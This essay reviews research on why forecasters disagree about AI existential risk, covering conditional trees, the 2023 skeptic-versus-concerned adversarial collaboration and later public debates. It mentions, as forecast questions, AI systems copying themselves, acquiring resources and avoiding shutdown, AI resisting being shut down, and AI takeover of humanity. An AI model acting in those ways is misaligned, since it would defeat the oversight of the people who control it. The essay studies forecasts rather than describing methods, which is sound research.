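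Questions like this are hard to find because people's near-term forecasts tend to be much closer together than their long-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035, while their estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of eight. Much of the disagreement may also be about what happens between 2030 and 2100. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the best near-term questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair.

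Several questions together could close more of the gap. If each closed 5% of the remaining gap, 14 questions would halve the disagreement. That assumes each question adds new information, which is doubtful, since one surprising advance in AI could determine many of the answers. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask participants how they would respond to combinations of answers.

### Growing better questions on trees

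If most questions settle very little, it is worth choosing carefully which ones to ask. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a way to get better questions from experts in *Conditional Trees* (2024). A conditional tree shows how a person's estimate of a distant event would change as earlier events happened. For example, a forecaster might start at 10%, move to 20% if one event happened by 2030, and move to 40% if a second also happened by 2050.

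The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The interviewee then brainstormed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that estimate a lot. The interviewee chose the best one, made it more specific, and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened, then did the same for later dates. The researchers offered $1,000 for a suggestion that led to one of the most valuable questions.

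The interviewers didn't ask how likely each event was, and later wished they had, because value of information (VOI) depends on it. Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events rather than more likely ones that would change their views less. A team then turned the suggestions into 75 questions with clear rules for resolving them, sometimes changing a threshold to make an event more likely.

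McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Eight superforecasters judged how much the answers would change their estimates. Nine of the 13 new questions had a higher value of information than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among those that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the new ones were 11 times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

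| Question | Average share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|
| *From the interviews* | |
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | 6.3% |
| AI systems deprive many people of basic rights, such as voting or access to their money (by 2030) | 3.6% |
| *From the platforms* | |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | 0.28% |
| A computer passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | 0.27% |

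The comparison favored the 13 new questions. They had been filtered, and people who write questions for forecasting platforms usually choose events that are interesting in themselves and aren't trying to find signs of extinction. The exact ratio of nine is unreliable because there were only eight judges, who spent no more than a minute on some forecasts. Even the best question would remove only about 6% of an average judge's uncertainty.

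Both the superforecasters and the experts tended to value questions about concrete harm from AI, but the experts were more interested in whether anyone had succeeded in aligning AI. We can't tell whether this difference came from expertise or from level of concern, because the experts who rated questions were all highly concerned and the superforecasters were relatively skeptical. To separate the two, researchers would need ratings from skeptical experts and worried superforecasters.

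The LessWrong forum essay *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* criticises asking everyone the same conditional questions. People who disagree often think in different categories, so an event that is key for one person may play no part in the other's thinking. Conditional trees partly avoid this because each interviewee chooses their own events, but the problem returns when someone else has to rate the questions.

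Another essay, *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, says its author can't use the cruxes from the 2023 study to update a model of the world. VOI and VOD measure how far an answer would move people, but not the reasoning that connects the answer to their estimate. The LessWrong essay suggests examining that reasoning directly by taking another person's model, keeping its structure, and putting in your own probabilities. If the skeptic did this with the concerned forecaster's model and got 15%, the two would know they disagree mainly about its structure. If the skeptic got 0.1%, they could compare their probabilities one by one.

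## What happened when opponents worked together for weeks

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work on the same project for weeks or months, and agree beforehand which results would count against each of them. An interview about conditional trees, by comparison, takes one forecaster about an hour. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method and proposed it as an alternative to the usual exchange in journals, where one scientist publishes a critique, the other replies and neither gives way. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) cites his 2003 claim that such projects would help scientific results build on one another.

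### The rules and the arbiter

Each side begins by describing the other's views in a way the other accepts as fair. The two sides then agree on a test, and each writes down what it predicts and which results would change its mind. Many also promise to publish the results, whatever they are. These steps are meant to stop people from explaining away unwelcome results.

Most projects benefit from an arbiter, a neutral person whom both sides trust. Arbiters settle disputes about design and keep busy people to their deadlines. Some told Isch and colleagues that they had paused heated meetings, or moved the opponents into separate email threads and negotiated with each side. One analyzed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, so she couldn't favor either side.

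The oldest project on Isch and colleagues' list dates from 1988, before Kahneman named the method. Miriam Erez had found that people work harder towards goals they have helped to set, while Gary Latham had found that goals set by someone else work just as well. They designed four experiments together, with Edwin Locke as the third party. The experiments showed that their earlier results had conflicted mainly because Erez's instructions stated the assigned goals curtly, while Latham's explained why the goals were reasonable. Both sets of results were sound under the conditions in which they were obtained.

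Erez and Latham could run another experiment whenever they disagreed. People who disagree about AI risk in 2100 can't do that, so they have to ask each other how possible events before then would change their forecasts.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

The Forecasting Research Institute had opponents work together in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament. The full report (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) described the project as a study of the method's "potential and pitfalls". *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed article in *Risk Analysis*, called it a study of the method's "limits".

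The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all taken part in the tournament and put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The organisers chose them because they had explained their forecasts well and seemed easy to work with. For the concerned group, the organisers wanted people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They began with names from the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

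The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls, each person had to summarize the other's view, and then the two looked for cruxes together. The organisers moderated about 35 of the calls and stepped in on the forum when a discussion turned hostile.

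Every participant forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
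| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians had begun to talk about regulation. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, which is the only reason given that sounds like it came from an argument. Another had moved some probability to an AI takeover that people survive, and the sixth gave no reason.

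Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typing error. The skeptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so they didn't move as a group in either direction.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might have misunderstood each other, expected different events by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or held different views of the world that go beyond AI.

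### Whether they understood each other

Some readers of the tournament's results had suspected that superforecasters had never properly heard the case for concern. This time the organisers asked the skeptics to read Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on AI and other material recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff. Most skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Afterwards, the skeptics' median forecast was 0.12%.

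At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. Both groups wrote that the skeptics' case rested on the number of things that would have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everyone, and the shortage of real examples. They wrote that the concerned case rested on rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, and the pressure on developers to cut corners.

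The lists differed in two ways. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post noticed that the skeptics' summary left out one concerned participant's argument that survival is what requires many things to go right. The skeptics were also much more likely to name precaution as one of the best reasons for concern, the idea that a disaster this bad deserves attention even if it is improbable. That is the natural argument for someone who gives the disaster a 0.1% chance, while someone who gives it 25% hardly needs it.

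Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate", which seems right. The organisers judged how well the lists matched, and didn't directly ask participants during the project whether the other side had understood them. Some participants complained in their comments that it hadn't. The evidence is also stronger for the skeptics, who received the extra reading and the sessions with specialists, so it is hard to blame their low estimates on ignorance of the arguments. The concerned group had no comparable course in the skeptics' arguments.

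### What would change each side's mind by 2030

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of the most promising and spent about an hour on each of four questions that were worded more carefully. The table shows each group's median value of information, as a share of the most that each person could learn. Every question resolves by 2030.

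| Question | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Do at least three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimate has halved? | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Are two major powers at war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Does an evaluator find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Does the median superforecaster from the tournament give extinction from AI at least 5%? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
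| Are top superforecasters over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | 0.00% | 0.45% |

Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that participants would infer that trusted colleagues had seen important new evidence, though it may be simple deference. Participants trusted the other side's experts less. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers changing their minds, seven wouldn't have changed their own forecast at all. One explained that these researchers think very differently from him and hadn't convinced him so far, so his response would depend on why they had changed their minds.

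The other differences follow from what each group was unsure about. The concerned group mostly assumed that AI would become powerful enough to be dangerous, and was unsure whether anyone would learn to control it. If most careful thinkers agreed by 2030 that someone had solved alignment in principle, the median concerned participant would have lowered their forecast from 25% to 2%. The median skeptic also gave this a 5% chance of happening, the same as the concerned group, but wouldn't have changed their forecast. Skeptics doubted that AI would seek power or be able to kill everyone, so they wanted to know about lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems behaving dangerously.

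Several popular topics turned out to be useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would have learned nothing about the risk from finding out whether the US economy grows by 4% a year, whether the government requires tests of AI systems before release, or whether AI becomes a partisan issue. Many participants thought 4% growth was neither very surprising nor clearly related to the risk.

The groups did disagree about whether growth would become much faster. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. Every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But even if they had agreed about growth, they might still have disagreed about its effect on the risk of catastrophe. Ten people thought such growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it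 and four saw no effect, and members of both groups disagreed with their own side. Some thought it would prove that AI was dangerously powerful, and others thought it would prove that people had learned to control it.

### The leading crux

The question most likely to bring the groups together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. One of two versions of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant, and the runner-up was best for only seven.

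Rosenberg and colleagues use a typical pair, whom they call Yael and Blake, to show how much answering the evaluator question would help. Yael, who was concerned about AI risk, put the chance of a yes at 31.5%, while Blake, a skeptic, put it at 15%.

| | Yael's risk estimate | Blake's risk estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
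| If the answer is no | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

The compromise between their probabilities of a yes is 22.2%. With this, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap to shrink from 22.7 points to 21.48, a narrowing of about 1.2 points or 5%. Averaging the two possible gaps gives a slightly smaller figure:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

or a narrowing of 1.0 points. They seem to have calculated the 5% on their logarithmic measure of disagreement and then applied it to the gap in percentage points. The difference is small, but it shows that even the headline result depends on the choice of scale.

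Blake's estimate would barely change with either answer, so any narrowing has to come from Yael. The expected gap between them stays at 22.7 points using Yael's probabilities and falls to 20.9 using Blake's. The groups as a whole showed a similar pattern. The median skeptic would have raised their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if an evaluator had found these abilities by 2030, but gave that only a 1% chance. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the case in which no evaluator has found them by then and concerned people become slightly less worried.

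Even the concerned participants interpreted a yes differently. Some would have been more worried because dangerous AI had come sooner than they hoped, while others would have been slightly reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time. One skeptic objected that a model might barely have the three abilities, and that the discovery would prompt people to improve their safeguards.

The estimates were also unstable. The concerned participants' median for a yes was 40% in the ten-minute version of this question but 25% in the hour-long version. Another question, about AI killing growing numbers of people in separate incidents, also had two versions. In the shorter one, the median concerned participant would have gone up to 37% if this happened, and in the longer one down to 17%. The wording differed a little, but if the estimate can rise in one version and fall in the other, the question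 is not yet a reliable measure of what someone believes.

### Closer estimates over a thousand years

Both groups expected powerful AI this century, which the study defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. The skeptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. But the skeptics doubted that such AI would lead to extinction by 2100.

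At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
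| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

So the concerned group gave a 40% chance to at least one of these outcomes, and the skeptics gave 30%. (The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40%, but medians of separate answers needn't add up to the median total.)

Rosenberg and colleagues present this as evidence that the two sides differ mainly about the longer term, but the longer period explains only part of the narrowing. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics'. For the wider set of outcomes, which includes milder disasters, it was less than five times as high before 2100 and 1.3 times as high over a thousand years. By these ratios, including milder disasters narrowed the gap far more than extending the period did.

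The forecasts for particular outcomes support this reading. The groups disagreed most about whether AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100. The concerned group gave this a 12% chance, and the skeptics gave it 0.02%. The skeptics were more pessimistic about a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI, giving it a 4% chance compared with the concerned group's 2%.

Both groups also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, though three of the 11 skeptics said never. Although the skeptics expected AI to surpass people at 95% of cognitive work by 2100, they had several reasons to expect people to stay in charge for another 350 years. They thought the last few per cent of tasks might matter a great deal, as with self-driving cars, and that machines might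 be slow to acquire physical skills or run short of useful training data. Their median estimate was also a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

Researchers could investigate these claims. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the gap between the skeptics' two dates as unexplained, and this gap may be the most promising place to look for a crux. If a skeptic came to believe that AI would be able to do the remaining 5% of tasks soon after the other 95%, the 2450 date would be hard to defend.

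### Long chains of argument

The fourth explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. They were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

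The evidence here is the thinnest of the four. It comes mostly from how people explained themselves while arguing about AI, and the organisers had chosen them because they disagreed about AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post made this point. If concerned people trust long arguments on every subject, they have a different way of thinking, but if they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The institute says it would like to find out whether the difference persists in other debates.

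Another commenter suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves. AI has never wiped anyone out, so a skeptic can simply point to history. A concerned person has to explain why the future will be different, which takes several steps no matter who makes the argument.

The first commenter accepted this explanation but thought it gave little comfort to the concerned side. In the commenter's view, long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and if one can't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records to raise their estimates even to 1 or 2%, its supporters should take that as strong evidence that it isn't good enough. The commenter added that supporters have more reason to fool themselves, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by going from 0.1% to 2%.

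This is a serious argument, but the study only partly supports it. The skeptics were chosen because they had stayed below 1% in a tournament designed to persuade people, so they were probably harder to persuade than the average superforecaster. The concerned group was also chosen for its views, and the skeptics' arguments didn't persuade it much either. That should count against the skeptics' arguments to some extent.

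It is also not obvious which side's conclusion depends on a longer chain of events. If extinction requires six things to go wrong, each with an even chance, its probability is 1.6%. If survival requires six things to go right, each with an even chance, the probability of extinction is 98.4%. The answers differ because people making these two calculations disagree about what happens if nobody does anything special, and neither group's list of arguments resolves that disagreement.

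### How much weight the study can bear

The organisers kept the study small, with 11 people on each side, to help participants engage deeply with one another. In groups this small, one person's change of mind can shift a median noticeably, and the skeptics' figure of 0.12% is not a reliable estimate of what skeptics in general believe. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reliably rank most of the questions against one another, although a few of the top cruxes held up when they allowed for chance.

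The difference in hours between the two groups weakens the result less than it seems to. The organisers asked for between three and ten hours a week, so the median skeptic worked the maximum and the median concerned participant worked not much more than the minimum. The authors say that skeptics had more to read and also chose to spend longer on their forecasts. If more hours made people converge, the skeptics should have moved most, but they hardly moved. However, a concerned group that had worked for 80 hours might have absorbed more of the skeptics' case.

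Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, had a stake in the subject. It paid for the study, its staff suggested many of the concerned participants and some of the skeptics' reading, and it supplied one of the specialists. One reason to involve it was that readers had complained that the tournament lacked people who could make the case for concern well. Open Philanthropy would presumably have liked to see the skeptics become more worried, so the main result doesn't look like a product of the funding. Readers might be more careful about the emphasis on agreement about the next thousand years.

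Definitions are a harder problem. The study's definition of existential catastrophe leaves out a future in which AI rules over a large and reasonably prosperous human population that can never regain control. Many people who worry about AI would count that as a catastrophe, and one concerned participant lowered their forecast because the definition excluded it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the LessWrong forum found several of the definitions confusing, and thought one criterion, which would take a team of human engineers to meet, would be much harder than the rest for models built to run on specialised hardware. Changing the definition doesn't remove the disagreement, though. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

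The 2030 limit probably restricted what the study could find more than anything else did. Rosenberg and colleagues reply that seven more years of evidence can't settle what will happen over the following seventy, and that better questions may exist. They also report a suggestion that people imagine different events when they read the same question. For example, when told that an AI system has resisted being shut down, a concerned person may picture a system that defies a powerful government, while a skeptic may picture a technicality.

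*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration on consciousness called INTREPID, warns of a related problem. When every theory has to make a prediction about the same experiment, the opponents may end up testing something peripheral to all of them. Similarly, a question about 2030 on which skeptics and concerned people both have definite forecasts may have little to do with why they disagree about 2100.

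### What former adversaries report

Knowing how often such projects change anyone's mind helps in judging whether the AI study failed. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people from 18 projects, mostly in psychology and economics, and 29 people from 13 projects responded. About 34% of respondents said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave answers amounting to "it's complicated". The results had often shown that each theory held in some conditions. One arbiter thought that both sides had tended to exaggerate beforehand.

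No survey respondent said that the results had favoured their opponent, while five complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough. If the losers had answered as often and as honestly as the winners, some should have said they had lost. People whose theories did badly may have ignored the survey, and motivated reasoning may also persist even with this method.

Most respondents found the work harder than an ordinary project, but most also thought the result was better, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again. These figures are probably too favorable, because everyone who answered came from a project that had been published or was close to publication. The figures therefore exclude people who had abandoned a project in anger.

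Whether the AI study looks better or worse than these projects depends on what counts as changing one's mind. Fifteen of its 22 participants ended with a different number, not counting the typing error, and 11 of them had moved towards the other side. That is a higher share than the scientists' 34%. But most of the moves were small and many had nothing to do with the discussion, so a survey that asked only whether people had updated would not have shown how little the discussion changed their estimates.

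The psychologists' dispute was also easier to resolve because Erez and Latham could both be right, one about curt instructions and the other about friendly ones. The forecasters were predicting a single outcome, whether humanity survives until 2100, so they couldn't settle their dispute that way. They came closest on questions about milder harms and longer periods, where people whose estimates had seemed hundreds of times apart gave similar answers.

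### Help from AI

Much of the extra work comes at the start, when opponents argue over definitions, measurements and methods of analysis. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues tried using AI in a psychology dispute about how readily members of minority groups catch people's attention. The paper's 18 authors include Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, who also worked on the survey of former adversaries.

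An AI system could plausibly take over some of an arbiter's duties. It could propose dozens of designs in an afternoon, point out where two people use the same word in different senses, and record what each predicted. It could also help with the problem of peripheral tests by searching for experiments on which both theories make confident predictions. It would be less suitable for deciding who had won, since both sides would need to trust it, and some participants in a dispute about AI risk would have an obvious reason not to. One dispute can't show whether such help works in general. Someone would have to randomly assign AI assistance to some of a few dozen collaborations, then compare how many finished with and without it and how highly outside experts rated their designs.

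### Convergence or an accurate account

The 2023 study failed to produce convergence, but convergence is a doubtful goal because people can converge on a mistake. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters both gave less than even odds to four AI results that then happened. Had they agreed on a number between their two forecasts, it would also have been below 50% for each result.

An accurate account of the disagreement can be useful even if nobody changes their mind. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, made a similar case for the tournament in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argued that policy debates depend on forecasts people rarely state, so it helps to set out what each group believes even if both are wrong. The 2023 study did this. The skeptics expected powerful AI by 2100, several of them considered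 their own estimates alarmingly high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity. Without the study, a minister might have assumed that skeptics think AI is harmless or will never amount to much.

By this measure the study partly succeeded. It ruled out some appealing explanations, such as ignorance of the arguments, and showed that many favourite topics of debate don't explain the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues also name four things that the groups disagree about: how soon AI will far surpass people at everything, how often it will develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They don't say how much each contributes. They could find out by asking the same people to forecast the risk again on the assumption that, for example, AI far surpasses humans in every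 domain by 2060. If the skeptics' forecast rose from 0.12% to 10%, timing would explain most of the dispute, but if it rose only to 0.5%, the main explanation would be one of the other three.

One way to check whether such an account is accurate is to ask a skeptic and a concerned participant a new question. Someone who has read the account should predict their answers better than someone who knows only their two probabilities.

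## What open debates, joint papers and argument maps have located

Many of the people with the best-known views on AI have also argued with each other directly, without a research team to choose the questions and collect their probabilities. They identified the point of disagreement quite precisely in several of these exchanges, but examples of anyone changing a forecast as a result are harder to find.

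### Written arguments in 2008 and 2021

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for weeks on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that one small project might discover how to build an AI that improves itself, and overtake the rest of the world very quickly. Hanson thought that powerful AI would need a huge stock of knowledge and many separate innovations, so firms would trade with one another and the whole economy would grow faster.

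The crux between Yudkowsky and Hanson was how far a single project could pull ahead, but they didn't agree on a test for it. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human Go players after a few days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side, while Hanson replied that success at one narrow game was weak evidence about general intelligence.

Yudkowsky had a longer series of conversations in 2021, mostly by text chat. He and Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, discussed whether an AI system capable enough to protect the world from dangerous AI would itself have to be dangerous. He and Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, argued about whether progress would be gradual. Christiano expected AI to speed up the economy visibly for years before it surpassed people, and Yudkowsky expected a more sudden jump. They struggled to find a bet because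 they expected similar things in the near future. Their best candidate was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this about an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%, so a medal would favour Yudkowsky's view by only about two to one.

In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano now sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds the rest of Christiano's picture remarkably close to the one he might have given in 2016. Five years of AI progress seem to have changed his timelines much more than his opponents have changed his view of how events will unfold.

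### Two worldviews in 2025

"AI 2027" and Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" both came out in April 2025. On 6 May Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", debated Kapoor online at a public event run by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. According to MacKenzie's *Live Debate*, they were to discuss whether a major turning point towards superhuman systems is imminent or whether treating AI as if it were human distorts public understanding. That question was a poor way to find a crux, because both claims could easily be true at once.

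Narayanan and Kapoor later explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why they find a middle ground hard to reach. They think each side has a coherent worldview, in which assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence support one another, so someone who takes half of each may contradict themselves. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong across their whole worldview.

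They give several examples of the two sides talking past each other. The "AI 2027" side often asks what the world will look like in 2027, and Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will look much like 2025. The "AI 2027" side then asks about 2035 or 2045 and sees the lack of a concrete scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios are meaningful only to people who already share the other side's assumptions.

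Scott Alexander, another of the "AI 2027" authors, wrote a long response that treated self-improving AI as a central crux. Self-improvement hardly matters to Narayanan and Kapoor, because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the system, for example in how quickly organisations can change, and a better design doesn't remove those limits. The two sides also misunderstood each other about human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections. Alexander answered that human brains didn't evolve to be as good as possible at forecasting. But Narayanan and Kapoor had meant people with polls, training and computers, so his answer didn't address their claim.

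Their explanation is useful, but they overstate how hard it is to mix the two views. In the same post they say that their arguments about the economy and about safety barely overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one set and reject the other. Someone could agree that firms will adopt AI slowly and still doubt their view that controlling it is, roughly, "not particularly hard". Plenty of people seem to hold a middle position like this.

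Narayanan and Kapoor also call their thesis as much a prescription as a prediction, which makes it harder to test. If governments deliberately slowed AI down and the 2030s turned out to be ordinary, their advice might deserve some of the credit. But that outcome would be a poor test of their forecast, or of the one in "AI 2027", which assumed no such slowdown.

### The joint essay of November 2025

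In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, a third "AI 2027" author, attended a two-day workshop hosted by Georgetown's CSET, which later published Lohn's paper. The participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who was also there, then wrote a first draft of what both sides seemed to believe. Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Narayanan and Kapoor rewrote it until each was satisfied. The result, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists 11 points of agreement.

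The essay first had to settle what its authors meant by "strong AGI". They chose AI systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. They all agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until systems like this are close. For most of the other agreements, each side added a view that the other rejects:

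| Joint statement | "AI 2027" authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI deployed within ten years would not be a normal technology | It will more likely than not arrive in that time | Nobody can build it in the lab alone, and learning from the real world takes time |
| AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Some of these benchmarks are important evidence about automated AI research | People will still be better at many jobs for at least 50 years |
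| At the end of 2029 AI may still be unreliable at simple errands | Developers will probably fix this within ten years | It will probably take much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | It will soon matter more than any earlier technology | It will spread gradually, like earlier general-purpose technologies |
| Alignment is unsolved, so we also need other safeguards | Those safeguards will fail against superhuman AI | They will help people manage AI's effects |
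| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Automated research could cause an explosion | Bottlenecks such as a lack of real-world data could prevent one |

The other agreements mostly concern policy. All the authors oppose giving today's AI control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decisions. They want AI companies to publish their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also agree that AI's spread through the economy is generally good.

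These policy agreements may be the essay's most valuable result. A minister who can't tell which side is right can still see that both sides would require independent audits. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in their newsletter that agreeing on policy matters more than agreeing on beliefs, and that even the easy measures will be hard to carry out.

The agreements about the future are weaker than they look, because many are only that something is possible or wouldn't be surprising. An author who gives AI a 25% chance of being unreliable at booking flights in 2029 and one who gives it an 80% chance could both sign a statement that this "may" happen. It also matters what counts as success. In 2025 Erdil, who expected full automation much later than Kokotajlo did, told Patel that AI would probably be able to book a flight by the end of that year. He seems to have meant managing it at all, while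 the standard in the joint essay is the reliability of a travel agent who never sends anyone to London instead of Paris.

One shared prediction, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, already looks doubtful. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Patel as writing in autumn 2026 that a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. It is debatable whether mathematics counts as science and how independently the model worked. Still, when opponents agree on a forecast, neither side has a reason to challenge it.

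### The disagreement they kept

The largest remaining disagreement is about where strong AGI could come from. "AI 2027" predicts that companies will automate AI research and then improve their systems very quickly inside the lab. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI becomes broadly capable only by being used, making mistakes and being adapted to particular workplaces, and that this process limits the pace however clever the system is.

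This comes close to a double crux. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if people develop and deploy strong AGI within ten years, and they think self-improving AI would make their view more likely to be wrong. "AI 2027" should become less credible if research is fully automated and AI still improves only as fast as firms can use it. A reader suggested a case in between, in which AI does 60 to 70% of research tasks but people still supply the creative ideas. Even if the automated 70% took no time, research would be at most 3.3 times faster. The essay doesn't specify how large a speed-up would count as evidence for either side.

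The two sides agree about the near future, which makes their dispute harder to settle, because an event favours one forecast over another only if they gave it different probabilities. Suppose a typical "AI 2027" author gives strong AGI by 2035 a 60% chance and a typical opponent gives it 5%. If it arrives by then, the result favours the first forecast by 12 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the second by 95 to 40, or about 2.4 to 1, but nobody will know until 2035. The two sides said they were working together on measurements that could tell the two futures apart sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early warning system.

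The exchange changed a few views, but none on the central question. Kokotajlo conceded on a podcast that his 2021 forecasts about AI's effects on society, unlike those about the technology, had mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of "AI 2027" moved their median dates for strong AGI later, from 2028 to 2030, 2031 to 2035 and 2031 to 2033 respectively. They attributed the changes to events and a better model. Kapoor was still arguing the other side in late 2026, when Bloggingheads.tv (2026) posted his debate with the writer Robert Wright about how revolutionary AI is.

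### Erdil and Barnett at Epoch AI

Erdil doesn't fit either of these worldviews. In 2025 he expected explosive economic growth, but he didn't find an intelligence explosion plausible and thought people were wrong to frame the problem as "alignment". Early that year, while still at Epoch AI, he discussed timelines with his colleague Matthew Barnett for about four hours on the organisation's podcast.

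Erdil and Barnett used economic growth as their milestone. Erdil thought AI would take 30 to 35 years to push US growth above 5% a year, and Barnett thought 10 to 15. Their disagreement centered on agency, the ability to make a sensible plan and stick to it. AI systems were already good at competition mathematics but still got stuck in loops when they tried to use a web browser.

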